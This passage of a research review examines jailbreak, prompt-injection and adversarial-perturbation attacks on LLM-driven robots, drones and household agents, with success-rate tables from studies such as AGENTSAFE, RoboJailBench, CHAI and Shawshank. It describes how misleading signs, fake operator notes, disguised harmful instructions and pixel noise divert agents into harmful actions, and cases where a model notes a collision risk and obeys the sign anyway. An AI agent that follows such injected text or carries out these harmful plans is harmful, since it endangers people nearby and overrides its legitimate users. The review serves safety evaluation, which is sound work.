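Huang and colleagues tested 20 requests on a real xArm 6 robot arm with GPT-4o. Of these, 18 got past the check and 12 achieved the intended action. The researchers used stand-ins, such as a toy for a person and plain water for a toxic liquid. They gave the planner the objects' coordinates so that perception errors would not dominate the result. A robot that had to find the objects itself would probably have failed more often.

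### BadNAVer: attacks on navigation

A robot can do harm without picking anything up, for instance by running into someone or blocking an exit. *BadNAVer* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacks agents that follow route instructions through photographs of real buildings. At each step, the model receives the instruction, its history and images of the places it can move to, and chooses where to go next.

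Lyu and colleagues wrote 200 harmful instructions covering physical harm, privacy violations, property damage and misleading behaviour. Many refer to people or objects that weren't in the original photographs, such as a person cleaning the floor, so the researchers used an image generator to add them.

They tried three attacks. The first replaces the route with a harmful instruction. The second does the same and adds a chatbot-style jailbreak prompt. The third puts the harmful instruction at the end of a normal route. The table shows the success rates.

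| Model | Harmful instruction alone | With jailbreak prompt | At the end of a normal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 56.5% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.8% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 94.3% | 83.8% | 88.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.0% | 76.8% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.5% | 54.3% | 94.3% |

The jailbreak prompt made the attack less successful on every model. Lyu and colleagues think suspicious wording in the prompts triggers a refusal. Lu and colleagues suggest that role-play attacks on planners fail because the role in the jailbreak conflicts with the role in the robot's own prompt. Neither team tested which explanation is right, and both could be.

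Larger models were more vulnerable to the attack hidden in a route. It succeeded 91.0% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 and 81.5% on the 2-billion-parameter version. The rates for Qwen2.5-VL were 94.3% on the larger version and 79.8% on the smaller one. A model that follows long instructions better is more likely to reach the harmful part at the end.

These rates probably overstate how often an agent would cause harm. For the human check, two experts read 150 of the agents' written navigation thoughts, which does not establish that the agents reached their targets. The raters also gave fairly low harmfulness scores, averaging between 1.8 and 3.1 out of 5 depending on the model and attack.

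Lyu and colleagues repeated the attacks on a real robot, five times for each attack and model. The attacks succeeded in all 15 attempts with InternVL3 and in 11 of 15 with Gemini 2.0. The attack hidden in a route worked in only two of five attempts with Gemini, compared with 92.5% of attempts in simulation. Five attempts are too few to explain the difference, but an attack that begins after a long harmless route has more chances to fail along the way.

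### Six requirements

Two surveys treat executability as the main difference between attacking a chatbot and attacking a robot. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) calls it the core challenge and separates valid commands, which RoboPAIR checks for, from working logic, which POEX adds. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) argues that executability determines which attacks matter physically. The experiments suggest that executability should be divided into more specific requirements, some with more evidence than others.

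1. **The right kind of output.** The attack has to ask for actions. Dolphins writes driving plans instead of calling robot functions, so RoboPAIR's improvement there, from 9 successes to 35, probably came mostly from asking for a plan rather than a story.

2. **Commands that exist.** Robey and colleagues blame PAIR's poor result on the Jackal, 5 successes out of 35, on errors in using the planner's API. This requirement is looser for agents such as those in AGENTSAFE, whose adapters translate ordinary words into commands.

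3. **Physical feasibility.** Blindfold's verifier provides the best evidence, because removing it nearly halved the overall success rate on GPT-4o and more than halved it on Phi-4. It checks only the preconditions that someone has written down. A knife slipping out of the gripper, as could happen in Lu and colleagues' tests, is outside its rules.

4. **Coherence over several steps.** Every command can be valid and the plan still fail, for instance if the robot pours before picking up the cup. Huang and colleagues' random extra steps show the cost directly: they helped requests get past the safety check but made the plan less likely to work. A chatbot attacker can add distracting text much more freely, because nobody has to carry it out.

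5. **A usable input channel.** The Go2 takes only spoken commands, so Robey and colleagues developed their prompts on a computer and then read them into the robot's phone app. POEX restricts its suffixes to English words that speech recognition can transcribe. Neither study measured how much worse an unrestricted attack would do by voice.

6. **A judge of outcomes.** An automated attack keeps whatever its judge rewards. GCG normally checks whether the answer begins with the expected words. When Lu and colleagues replaced this check with their four-part judge and changed nothing else, the share of executable harmful plans rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on all three open models. Changing only the optimisation objective made little difference on two models and lowered the share by 6 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Making both changes gave the best results on Ministral and Qwen, but on Llama the new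 judge alone did slightly better.

POEX uses the new judge's scale both to decide when to stop searching and to score its final results, which favours POEX if the judge makes systematic mistakes. The judge also scores written plans rather than their execution, and the real Franka arm failed in 27 of 60 attempts, mostly for reasons that weren't visible in the plan.

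## How often do carried-over attacks end in a harmful action?

Jailbreaks written for chatbots seldom get a simulated household robot to do harm, and they usually work less well than asking for the harmful action in plain words. Most of the evidence comes from AGENTSAFE, in which Liu and colleagues tested six chat jailbreaks and followed each attempt from the instruction to the final state of the simulated room. Attacks adapted to robots do better, and in a simulator test from October 2026, five of them caused the intended harm in 42% to 48% of attempts on average, depending on the planner. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count as a success.

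### How AGENTSAFE scores an attempt

AGENTSAFE has 45 scenes in the AI2-THOR simulator, set in kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms, with 104 objects the robot can use. Liu and colleagues wrote 1,350 hazardous tasks for these scenes and sorted them by who or what each task would harm, an idea they took from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Pushing a heavy bookshelf towards a person counts as harm to a human, pouring water onto a laptop as harm to the environment, and reaching into a running blender as harm to the robot, which they call self-harm. The researchers rewrote every task with each of the six text jailbreaks (JailBroken, DeepInception, PAP, MultiLingual, Cipher and ReNeLLM), producing 8,100 disguised instructions.

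The same two adapters, one for objects and one for actions, translate every model's output for the simulator, so differences in results between models should come from the models themselves.

Each attempt gets three separate scores, for refusal, valid planning and execution. In the blender task, a model that objects that the blades would wreck its hand has refused. A plan to go to the blender, switch it on and put its hand inside is valid, meaning that it is complete, coherent and executable. In the July 2025 version, GPT-4 made both judgements by reading the model's answer. The attempt counts as an execution only if the adapters can turn the plan into commands and the simulator then ends up in the state that the task specifies. If the model responds to a jailbreak with a short story about a blender, the attempt counts as none of the three.

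### GPT-4o, stage by stage

The July 2025 results for GPT-4o on tasks that would damage the robot show how a jailbreak can make an attack worse. Liu and colleagues report the refusals, valid plans and executions, and the other two rows are calculated from those figures.

| Outcome | Plain instruction | Jailbroken instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 21.78% | 48.28% |
| Valid plan | 66.22% | 18.86% |
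| Neither | 12.00% | 32.86% |
| Executed | 11.33% | 5.99% |
| Share of valid plans executed | 17.1% | 31.8% |

With 450 tasks in the category, the plain instructions led to 98 refusals, 298 valid plans and 51 executions. If every execution began with a valid plan, the execution rate is the share of instructions that produced a plan multiplied by the share of those plans that the robot carried out:

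- Plain: 66.22% × 17.1% = 11.33%
- Jailbroken: 18.86% × 31.8% = 5.99%

The attack became less effective only at the planning stage, where the share of attempts that produced a valid plan fell by about 47 percentage points. Extra refusals account for 26.5 of those points, probably because the disguises looked suspicious. The other 21 or so come from attempts in which GPT-4o neither refused nor produced a usable plan. These failures offer defenders little reassurance, because nothing detected the danger.

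The plans GPT-4o still produced when jailbroken were nearly twice as likely to work as those it produced otherwise. If the share of plans that worked had stayed at 17.1%, the execution rate would have dropped to about 3%. The increase seems more likely to reflect selection than an improvement in the robot's skill. The tasks GPT-4o could still plan under a confusing prompt were probably the simpler ones, which are also easier to carry out. The jailbroken column also averages six very different attacks, some of which may degrade plans less than others.

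Even with plain instructions, the robot carried out only about one in six of GPT-4o's valid plans. Four of the five agents in this experiment carried out 64% to 70% of harmless instructions, so poor execution in general is not enough to explain this low rate. The simulator may support self-destructive actions less well than housework.

In the text of the July version, Liu and colleagues write that jailbreaking lowered refusals, but their tables show refusals rising for every model except GLM. The tables are more reliable because they contain the measurements. They are also consistent with two other experiments on robots. Chat jailbreaks did worse than direct requests on BadRobot's planners, and adding a jailbreak prompt weakened the attack on all five of BadNAVer's navigation agents.

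### Nine more models

In October 2025 Liu and colleagues replaced the experiment with a new one, which they published at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. The new experiment covers nine other models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and uses GPT-4o to judge plans. Its results shouldn't be pooled with those of the first experiment, but they help check whether jailbreaks backfire on other models.

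They mostly did. The table compares plain and jailbroken instructions for tasks that would harm a person, on the five models with both results available. Liu and colleagues report the plain results directly. The jailbroken figures are averages over the six attacks, calculated from their detailed results. GPT-5-mini's average leaves out the translation attack, for reasons explained below.

| Model | Plain: refused / valid plan / executed | Jailbroken: refused / valid plan / executed |
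|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.1% / 6.4% / 1.1% | 64.4% / 2.8% / 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 85.6% / 12.4% / 5.9% | 47.3% / 1.1% / 0.7% |
| Hunyuan-vision | 40.4% / 48.9% / 19.3% | 31.8% / 27.6% / 6.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.2% / 80.0% / 70.6% | 26.9% / 7.4% / 5.6% |
| Step-v1-8k | 0.4% / 79.1% / 40.7% | 1.9% / 44.7% / 14.7% |

On average, executions fell on every model. Of the 30 combinations of model and attack behind these averages, only two led to more executions than the plain instruction. These were the translation attack on GPT-5-mini and ReNeLLM on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ReNeLLM raised the rate from 1.1% to 3.4%, a difference of a few instructions.

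The attacks backfired for a different reason than in the July experiment, where more than half of GPT-4o's lost plans had turned into refusals. Here average refusals fell on both Claude models and on Hunyuan, as a chat researcher would expect, but the robots still did less harm because the models stopped producing workable plans. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' long stories and disguises, which make the instruction less clear. Claude Opus 4 was the extreme case, with 0% refusals and 0% valid plans under the cipher and JailBroken attacks in all three harm categories. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have given both attacks a perfect score, although the robot never did anything harmful. Zeros that uniform could also come from a technical fault, such as blocked or empty answers, so they are weak evidence about how Claude reacts to ciphers.

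The two columns may also rest on different numbers of tasks. Most of the plain percentages are consistent with a total of 450 instructions, and most of the jailbroken ones with about 114 for each attack and category. If the smaller set was harder, that would explain part of the drop, but it would have to be far harder to explain GPT-5-mini's whole drop from 70.6% to 5.6%.

### Which jailbreaks leave a usable plan?

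Averaging the same results by attack shows that the number of refusals is a poor guide to which attack is dangerous. The averages cover all three harm categories and seven models, with GPT-5-mini excluded from every row.

| Jailbreak | Refused | Valid plan | Executed | Share of valid plans executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 29.4% | 30.9% | 13.8% | 45% |
| ReNeLLM | 20.5% | 42.0% | 12.2% | 29% |
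| Cipher | 5.9% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 51% |
| MultiLingual | 63.5% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 38% |
| JailBroken | 6.4% | 11.9% | 4.1% | 34% |
| DeepInception | 11.3% | 27.5% | 2.5% | 9% |

Cipher and JailBroken met the fewest refusals, but in about 80% of attempts the model neither refused nor produced a plan. Both attacks can involve encoded text, and a model that decodes a message or answers in code may not name any object that the adapter can find. PAP, which adds persuasive arguments to a request, met nearly five times as many refusals as either of them but still led to harmful actions most often, probably in part because it leaves the request in ordinary language.

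DeepInception fails at a later stage, when the robot has to carry out the plan. The judge accepted plans produced by its nested stories in more than a quarter of attempts, but the robots carried out only about one in eleven of those plans. On the Doubao model, 64% of the attempts to harm a person led to a valid plan and under 2% led to an execution. A plan spread over several fictional characters may look coherent to a language model but make no sense as commands for one robot. Whatever the cause, the low execution rate is a strong reason not to trust a judge's opinion that a plan is executable.

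Refusal rates under the translation attack differ too much between models for an average to describe any of them well. Doubao refused 99% of translated instructions, and Claude Opus 4, Qwen-VL-Plus and Hunyuan also refused most of them. GLM-4.5v refused 4% to 11%, and Step-v1-8k refused none.

Refusals also depend on who or what would be harmed. Across the six attacks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused an average of 27% of the instructions that would damage the robot, 26% of those that would damage its surroundings, and 64% of those that would hurt a person. The planners in BadRobot also complied with requests for sabotage far more readily than with requests for violence.

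### A result to set aside

GPT-5-mini's score for the translation attack is the only result in the CVPR version that would overturn the general finding. Liu and colleagues report that translated instructions led GPT-5-mini to a valid plan 90.00% of the time and to execution 90.00% of the time, with no refusals. They report the same three figures for harm to the robot, the environment and humans.

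Several things make this hard to believe. Three categories of different tasks would have to produce the same result to two decimal places, and the robot would have had to carry out every valid plan in each. No other attack on GPT-5-mini had an execution rate above 24%. The highest execution rate for any attack on the other seven models in these tables, in any category, is 33.91%. The number doesn't fit the usual sample size either, since 90% of 114 is not a whole number. It would fit if exactly 110 instructions had produced a score in all three categories, which is possible but would be another coincidence.

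The perception scores for the same runs differ between categories, as real measurements would, so the agent probably ran and the error came later, perhaps when someone compiled the planning and execution scores. Doubao's 99.12% refusal rate for translated instructions also repeats across all three categories, but this is less suspicious because it means one exception in 114, and a score that close to 100% has little room to vary.

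Including the single figure would raise GPT-5-mini's average execution rate for jailbroken instructions that harm people from 5.6% to 19.7%, which is still far below the 70.6% for plain instructions.

### RoboJailBench

AGENTSAFE measures what happens when chat attacks are used on a robot. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke and colleagues, May 2026) tests attacks designed for robots, but it scores only whether a model agrees to a request and uses no robot or simulator.

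The benchmark sorts harm into 18 categories. Yeke and colleagues built the list by having a language model summarise two safety standards for industrial robots, ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, then merging and extending the result by hand using accident reports and Asimov's laws. Some categories, such as theft, hateful conduct and misuse of data, are familiar from chatbot benchmarks, but excessive force, crushing and collisions with other robots would be unusual there.

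The harmful and harmless goals for each image are both possible in the scene. For a picture with a water bottle, the harmful goal is to smash it against the counter and the harmless one is to put it away in a drawer. A model can't do well by refusing everything, because it would fail every harmless goal. The combined score is the harmonic mean 2SU/(S + U), where S is the share of harmful goals that the model rejects and U is the share of harmless goals that it accepts. The score is zero if either share is zero.

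Besides the 500 images from existing datasets, the benchmark has a set of its own, RJB-Instructions, with five generated images for each of the 18 categories. Without any attack, the models did well on all six sets taken together:

| Model | Harmful goals rejected | Harmless goals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.28% | 94.91% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 96.24% | 99.49% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 95.99% | 95.87% |
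| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.71% | 97.09% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 88.39% | 97.56% |

The only model on the list that was built for robots rejected the fewest harmful goals. Yeke and colleagues chose it as the target for RoboPAIR and the three versions of BadRobot. The next table gives the percentage of harmful goals it accepted, with BadRobot's conceptual deception listed as "Harmless rewording".

| Image set | No attack | Harmless rewording | RoboPAIR | Role-play | Safety misalignment |
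|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo2VLM | 1 | 29 | 25 | 21 | 1 |
| DROID | 3 | 37 | 17 | 11 | 3 |
| RJB-Instructions | 4 | 94 | 81 | 7 | 8 |
| RoboVQA | 25 | 96 | 78 | 47 | 11 |
| PhysicalAI-AV (driving) | 1 | 98 | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| RH20T | 35 | 99 | 69 | 43 | 30 |

On the benchmark's own images, harmless rewording got the model to accept all 30 goals involving physical safety but only 12 of the 15 involving illegal activity. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that a model can spot crimes more easily than dangerous movements.

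Safety misalignment did worse than no attack on RoboVQA and RH20T, probably more because of the test than the attack. The attack exploits planners that refuse in words but still output the commands. Here the model could answer only "okay" or "deny", so it could not do both.

The restricted answer also limits what we can conclude from the higher rates. Yeke and colleagues formally define an attack as successful if the model's output achieves the harmful goal, but their scoring program looks for the word "okay". A model that accepts a goal might still write an impossible plan or detect the danger at a later step. The model receives one still image and no feedback on what its actions would have done. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge the single image as a limitation and suggest adding a physics simulator.

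The format could equally make a model look safer than it is. The prompt includes an instruction to answer "deny" if the request is malicious, which both reminds the model to check and gives it an easy way to refuse. Deployed planners often have neither, and adding both made the software agents in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* refuse far more often. Gemini Robotics-ER's 88% rejection rate may therefore be higher than it would be if the model were planning.

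Harmless rewording in particular has another problem, because it may sometimes remove the harm along with the malicious words. The original goals are openly malicious, as the prompt that generated most of them required. But if "ram the object to clear the path" became "move forward along the path", a model that answered "okay" would be agreeing to a reasonable request, and an acceptance test would still count that as a successful attack.

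### From acceptance to harm

The October 2026 test by Wang and colleagues required the attacked agents to act. It was mainly meant to compare guardrails, but it included runs without one. The agents received 300 hazardous instructions from SafeAgentBench, covering ten kinds of risk such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, in more than 80 simulated floor plans. The planner wrote low-level commands directly, without an adapter.

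The next table shows the percentages of harmful outcomes alongside RoboJailBench's acceptance rates, which are averaged over its six image sets. POEX was not part of RoboJailBench.

| Attack | Accepted, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Harm occurred, GPT-4o | Harm occurred, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | 75.6 | 32.43 | 28.86 |
| RoboPAIR | 56.7 | 49.66 | 52.24 |
| Role-play | 21.6 | 55.29 | 44.48 |
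| Safety misalignment | 9.0 | 48.12 | 41.47 |
| POEX | – | 53.20 | 42.47 |

Harmless rewording drops from first place to last. Its rate of harmful actions on GPT-4o was 32.43%, while the average for all five attacks was 47.74%. It also had the lowest rate on DeepSeek-V3.2, where the average was 41.91%. Safety misalignment rises in the ranking and works about as well as most of the other attacks once the planner has to write commands.

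Rewording may make a model more likely to accept an instruction but leave the instruction less usable. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in innocent language while keeping the harmful physical behaviour, and a rewrite that avoids mentioning the danger could easily lose a detail that the harm depends on. The original BadRobot results also fit this explanation. On GPT-4o, rewording ranked second of the three versions by number of harmful commands, a stage between acceptance and harm.

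The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests used different models, tasks and answer formats, and any of these differences could change how the attacks rank. Settling the question would require giving one planner the same reworded instructions and recording both whether it accepted them and what the robot then did.

The harm rates are high considering how often these agents fail at ordinary tasks. Without a guardrail, the GPT-4o agent completed 64.77% of safe tasks and the DeepSeek agent 61.87%. If the hazardous tasks were equally difficult, a fully compliant GPT-4o agent would complete about 65% of them too. The attacks led it to cause harm at about 74% of that rate, and role-play at 85%.

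The jailbreaks' contribution is unclear without results for the same instructions without jailbreaks, but earlier work on SafeAgentBench suggests that they may have added little. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), agents refused only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's hazardous instructions, and the most dangerous agent carried out 69% of the detailed ones with no jailbreak. That is more than any attack achieved in October 2026. The agents were different, so this doesn't prove that the jailbreaks were useless, but there was evidently little refusal to overcome.

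### Why published rates disagree

The most important difference between studies is what they count as a successful attack. Given the same plain instructions for AGENTSAFE's self-harm tasks, GPT-4o failed to refuse 78%, wrote a valid plan for 66% and carried out 11%. A researcher could accurately report any of the three as an attack success rate. RoboJailBench's rates belong with the non-refusal rate, most of POEX's results with the planning rate, and those from the October 2026 test with the execution rate.

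An attack's success rate also means little without the corresponding rate for plain requests. In RoboJailBench, harmless rewording scored 99% on RH20T and 98% on the driving images. Without an attack, the model had already accepted 35% of the RH20T goals but only 1% of the driving goals, so the attack made much more difference on the driving images. Some attacks do worse than plain requests. PAP got Step-v1-8k to carry out 29% of the instructions that would harm a person, compared with 41% when the instructions were given plainly.

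Two studies of the same model aren't necessarily comparable, because the software around the model also affects the results. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in two agent designs on plain instructions to harm people. With ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, it refused 51% of the instructions and carried out under 3%. With ProgPrompt, in which the model writes the plan as a program, it refused none and carried out 33%. The percentages suggest that each design was tested on only 40 or 50 instructions, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. It also agrees with POEX's finding that a code-writing prompt alone can make planners far more compliant.

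Tasks can matter as much as models. With the model, attack and scoring rule held fixed, RoboJailBench's results for harmless rewording still ranged from 29% to 99% depending on the images and goals. Most of the tests that measure outcomes take place in simulated homes, so their rates may not hold in a warehouse or a hospital. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* criticises embodied benchmarks in general for this narrow focus.

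These differences can add up to a large gap. GPT-4o carried out 6% of jailbroken self-harm tasks in AGENTSAFE but did the intended harm in 48% of attempts in the October 2026 test, even though both used AI2-THOR. The October test used attacks meant for robots, hazards that SafeAgentBench had already shown to be executable, and a planner that wrote the simulator's own commands. No experiment has changed only the attack, so the eightfold difference does not measure how much better robot-specific attacks are.

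Judges also add some uncertainty. RoboJailBench avoids this by matching a word, but this measures very little. AGENTSAFE checks executions against the simulator but uses a language model to judge refusals and plans, and the DeepInception results show how widely judgments of plans can differ from what is executed. In part of the October 2026 test, GPT-4o planned the actions, wrote the reworded instructions and judged the outcome. Replacing only the planner with DeepSeek-V3.2 provides a partial check. Harmless rewording still ranked last, so its low rank doesn't depend on GPT-4o judging its own actions.

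## Can harmful instructions reach an agent through what it sees?

Yes. In tests, signs and notes in an agent's surroundings changed its decision anywhere from almost never to over 90% of the time. Such text seems to work best when the user's order leaves the agent a choice, such as which roof to land on, and less well when it contradicts the order. Some agents adopt a harmful plan from what they see but fail to carry it out, so their limited ability may be protecting people for now.

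### What the attacker controls

Someone attacking a chat model supplies both the request and the picture. An embodied agent's orders may come from an innocent user, so the attacker can only place something like a note or a poster where the agent will see it. The attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask, where the camera will be or how good the light will be, and may get only one try.

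In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) express the attacker's problem as choosing a text t to maximise

E_p[L(f(x ⊕ t, p), y*)].

Here x ⊕ t is the scene with the text in it, p is the user's request, f is the model, y* is the output the attacker wants, and L measures how well the model's output matches y*. E_p is the average over the requests the user might make. A chat attacker chooses p, so they don't need this average. The uncertainty about p may matter less than it seems, because people tend to ask about what is in front of them. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of attacks on smart glasses, gives the example of safety questions near stairs, which an attacker can anticipate without knowing the exact words.

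The changing view is a bigger problem for attackers. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed misleading signs for a drone that uses GPT-4o to choose a landing site. Signs tailored to a single image succeeded 84.35% of the time on the images they were made for, but only 48.44% on new ones. Signs designed for several images at once succeeded 72.75% of the time on those images and 71.38% on new ones, so they work better for an attacker who can't predict the camera's position.

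Optimised pixel noise is the least reliable kind of attack under uncertainty. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) computed noise that made an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL follow misleading instructions about 94% of the time. The same approach succeeded at most 14% of the time on InternVL and 1% on GPT-4o, even though the models received the images digitally, with no loss from printing and photographing them.

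Readable text is much more robust. Ling and colleagues put printed text in front of a ground vehicle's camera and report that the attack succeeded over 80% of the time under changes in distance, text rotation, lighting and motion blur.

A moving agent also sees the same sign repeatedly. Each new image is another chance for the text on the sign to work, but also another chance for the model to detect the attack. Most of the experiments use single images, so there is little evidence about which effect is stronger.

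### Misleading signs for drones and cars

The attacker in CHAI can't touch the vehicle or its software, but knows the model's task and instructions and can query the model in advance. A second language model proposes short phrases and uses the target model's answers to find which ones work. A search program then picks the best combination of phrase and colours.

Burbano and colleagues added these signs to images for three tasks: choosing a roof for an emergency landing, choosing a car's next action, and finding a particular police car from the air. They also printed signs for a small robotic car, which should have stopped because another vehicle was in its way. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, without and with a sign. The first three rows cover images that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

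| Test | GPT-4o: no sign / sign | InternVL2.5-8B: no sign / sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% / 71.38% | 21.88% / 52.22% |
| Finding a police car | 0% / 91.00% | 15.00% / 66.50% |
| Driving | 2.08% / 81.92% | 33.08% / 51.25% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.28% / 87.76% | 17.40% / 54.29% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the route | 4.28% / 92.50% | 17.40% / 42.14% |

The printed signs worked about as well on GPT-4o as the digital ones, which is strong evidence that attacks using readable text still work in the physical world. However, the researchers scored the commands the model gave in response to photographs from the car's camera, so the last two rows count dangerous commands, not collisions.

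A test in a flight simulator came closer to measuring an outcome. The drone approached two roofs and kept taking new images. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. A sign presenting the cluttered roof as safe diverted it in 92% of runs, despite changes in altitude, angle and light, so repeated observation evidently didn't protect the drone here.

The wording of a sign mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task, GPT-4o followed signs with poorly chosen words 6.3% of the time, even after the search had optimised their colours. Better words in plain colours raised the rate to 25.5%, and optimising both raised it to 72.75%.

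GPT-4o's output sometimes identified the danger before following the sign. In one test with the robotic car, it stated that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that the way was safe. CHAI is better described as prompt injection than as a jailbreak, the term Burbano and colleagues use, because a drone looking for somewhere to land has no refusal to overcome. The sign gives it false information that leads it to choose the wrong place.

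### A harmful order on the wall

Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, tested an attack closer to a jailbreak, called Shawshank. It puts an openly harmful order in the scene, such as an order to smash a vase. The attacker can't access the model or its instructions or speak to the robot, but can write, stick or project text onto a surface.

Shawshank starts from information about the room and generates variations on official-looking notices. One language model rewrites the text, a stand-in VLM plans from it, and an evaluator scores the plan and suggests improvements. This cycle runs for up to ten rounds. The text must be short enough to fit on a wall, and another step suggests where to put it.

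The benchmark has 544 scenes from AI2-THOR, with 3,957 harmful instructions and 1,632 ordinary ones. In the main comparison with other attacks, which appears to use Qwen3-VL, Shawshank succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 68% for the chatbot attack Cipher, its strongest competitor, 63% for RoboPAIR, and 56%, 34% and 30% for the three versions of BadRobot. Cipher seldom led to a harmful action in AGENTSAFE, so its high score here is a reason to be cautious about these results. Li, Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers and did not require the robot to reach a harmful outcome.

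Harmful instructions succeeded more often when the same words were placed in the scene instead of given directly. The success rate rose from 29% to 57% for plain instructions and from 46% to 75% for Shawshank's rewritten ones. This fits the finding by Azulay and colleagues that safety training in text does not automatically cover harmful intent in pictures. The results also suggest that Shawshank does overcome refusals in some cases, which would make it an injected jailbreak.

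But the jailbreak test includes no order from a user, so the results don't show whether text on a wall would override a legitimate order. A second test comes closer by giving the agent an ordinary household task and adding text meant to stop it from doing the task. Li, Kang and colleagues call this denial of service. When the attack succeeds, the agent rejects a safe request, which is the reverse of a jailbreak.

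| Model | Harmful instructions that succeeded | Ordinary tasks planned, no attack | Ordinary tasks planned, disruptive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 75% | 60% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 25% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 32% | 12% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5 | 30% | 23% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 22% | 14% |

The written results put GPT-4o's drop in ordinary tasks at 56.6%, but a fall from 53% to 13% is about 75%. Qwen3-VL may rank at the top partly because the attack was designed with a stand-in model that was also a Qwen VLM.

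All of this took place in simulation, and the researchers added the text to the camera images digitally. The attack worked about equally well on walls, tables, floors and the camera itself, with success rates between 73.6% and 75.2%. The differences might be larger with a real camera, which could view a note on the floor from a steep angle or miss it altogether.

Li, Kang and colleagues describe Shawshank as the first indirect jailbreak of an embodied agent. CHAI, which misleads a drone, appeared a month earlier, so Shawshank is the first only if CHAI's attack doesn't count as a jailbreak.

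### Text that contradicts the user

Agents are harder to redirect when a user has given a clear order. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a real robot workspace with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. They asked a model to put a fruit in the blue basket. Most of the notes they tried told it to use a different basket or avoid the blue one. The model wrote a plan, but the arm did not move.

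Across 20 notes, three layouts and three wordings of the order, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never changed the result. Notes that only labelled a basket or an area never worked, probably because the order already specified where the fruit should go. Notes written to look like messages from the system, the operator or a safety authority worked best, succeeding 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini.

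The attack succeeded more often on Gemini when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule (41.2%) than when the operator gave a simple order (21.3%). Notes that rewrote the rule had no effect on any model unless the operator had stated a rule. The mistakes were harmless ones about fruit, so the study measures whether models follow instructions from the wrong source, not whether they carry out harmful ones.

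Chang and colleagues found even lower rates with plain text in the corner of an image. They tested seven models on image editing and household tasks. Most models could read the text, but without a defence, none followed misleading instructions more than 11.5% of the time in the main comparison. They counted an attack as successful if the plan moved closer to the attacker's goal than to the user's. That is a fairly loose standard, which makes the low rates more striking.

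Ignoring every sign is a poor solution, however, because a household robot should heed a label warning that the microwave is broken. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text, but also only 3.7% of the helpful text. GPT-4o followed 8% of the misleading text and 65% of the helpful text, which is probably closer to what a user would want.

Text aimed at one robot can also affect others. *When Prompts Control Robots*, by Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), describes a simulated household in which a single call to GPT-4o-mini chooses the actions of several robots. Text in one robot's observations could influence its teammates because the model processed all their observations together. The system could not read signs, so the researchers added the text directly to the list of observations. They expect errors in reading a real sign to lower the success rate.

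### Making an object vanish

An attacker can also change what the agent detects without using any instructions. *ADVEDM* (2025) describes two attacks that add faint noise to a camera image. One makes the model miss an object, such as a pedestrian, and the other makes it detect an object that isn't there.

Earlier attacks of this kind tended to disrupt the model's understanding of the whole image. A robot that has been asked to move a cup and sees neither cup nor table reports an error and does nothing. ADVEDM tries to change one object and leave the rest alone. To remove an object, it minimises

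w₁L_cls + w₂L_p + w₃L_fix.

L_cls measures how closely the model's summary of the whole image matches the name of the object. L_p penalises any difference between the patches that contained the object and blank patches. L_fix penalises changes to the rest of the image, giving more weight to the parts the model attends to. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ balance the three terms. The attack requires grey-box access, meaning the attacker needs the vision and text encoders, which are often public, but not the language model that makes the decisions.

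ADVEDM's more restrained approach works better when the model has to make a decision. One older attack changed how models described the target object in 85.2% of ordinary images, compared with 76.8% for ADVEDM's removal attack. But on a driving benchmark, the older attack produced the intended wrong decision 14.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% for ADVEDM. On images of a robot arm's workspace, removing an object succeeded 68.8% of the time and adding one 64.5%. As with the jailbreaks in AGENTSAFE, an attack that confuses the model too much doesn't produce output the robot can use.

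ADVEDM is an adversarial perturbation, not a jailbreak, because there is no refusal to overcome, so training the model to refuse harmful requests would not help. The attack also changes the pixels after the camera captures them, so an attacker who can only place objects in the room can't use it in this form. Visual backdoors such as BEAT avoid this limit by using an ordinary object as the trigger.

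### Hijacked plans on a phone

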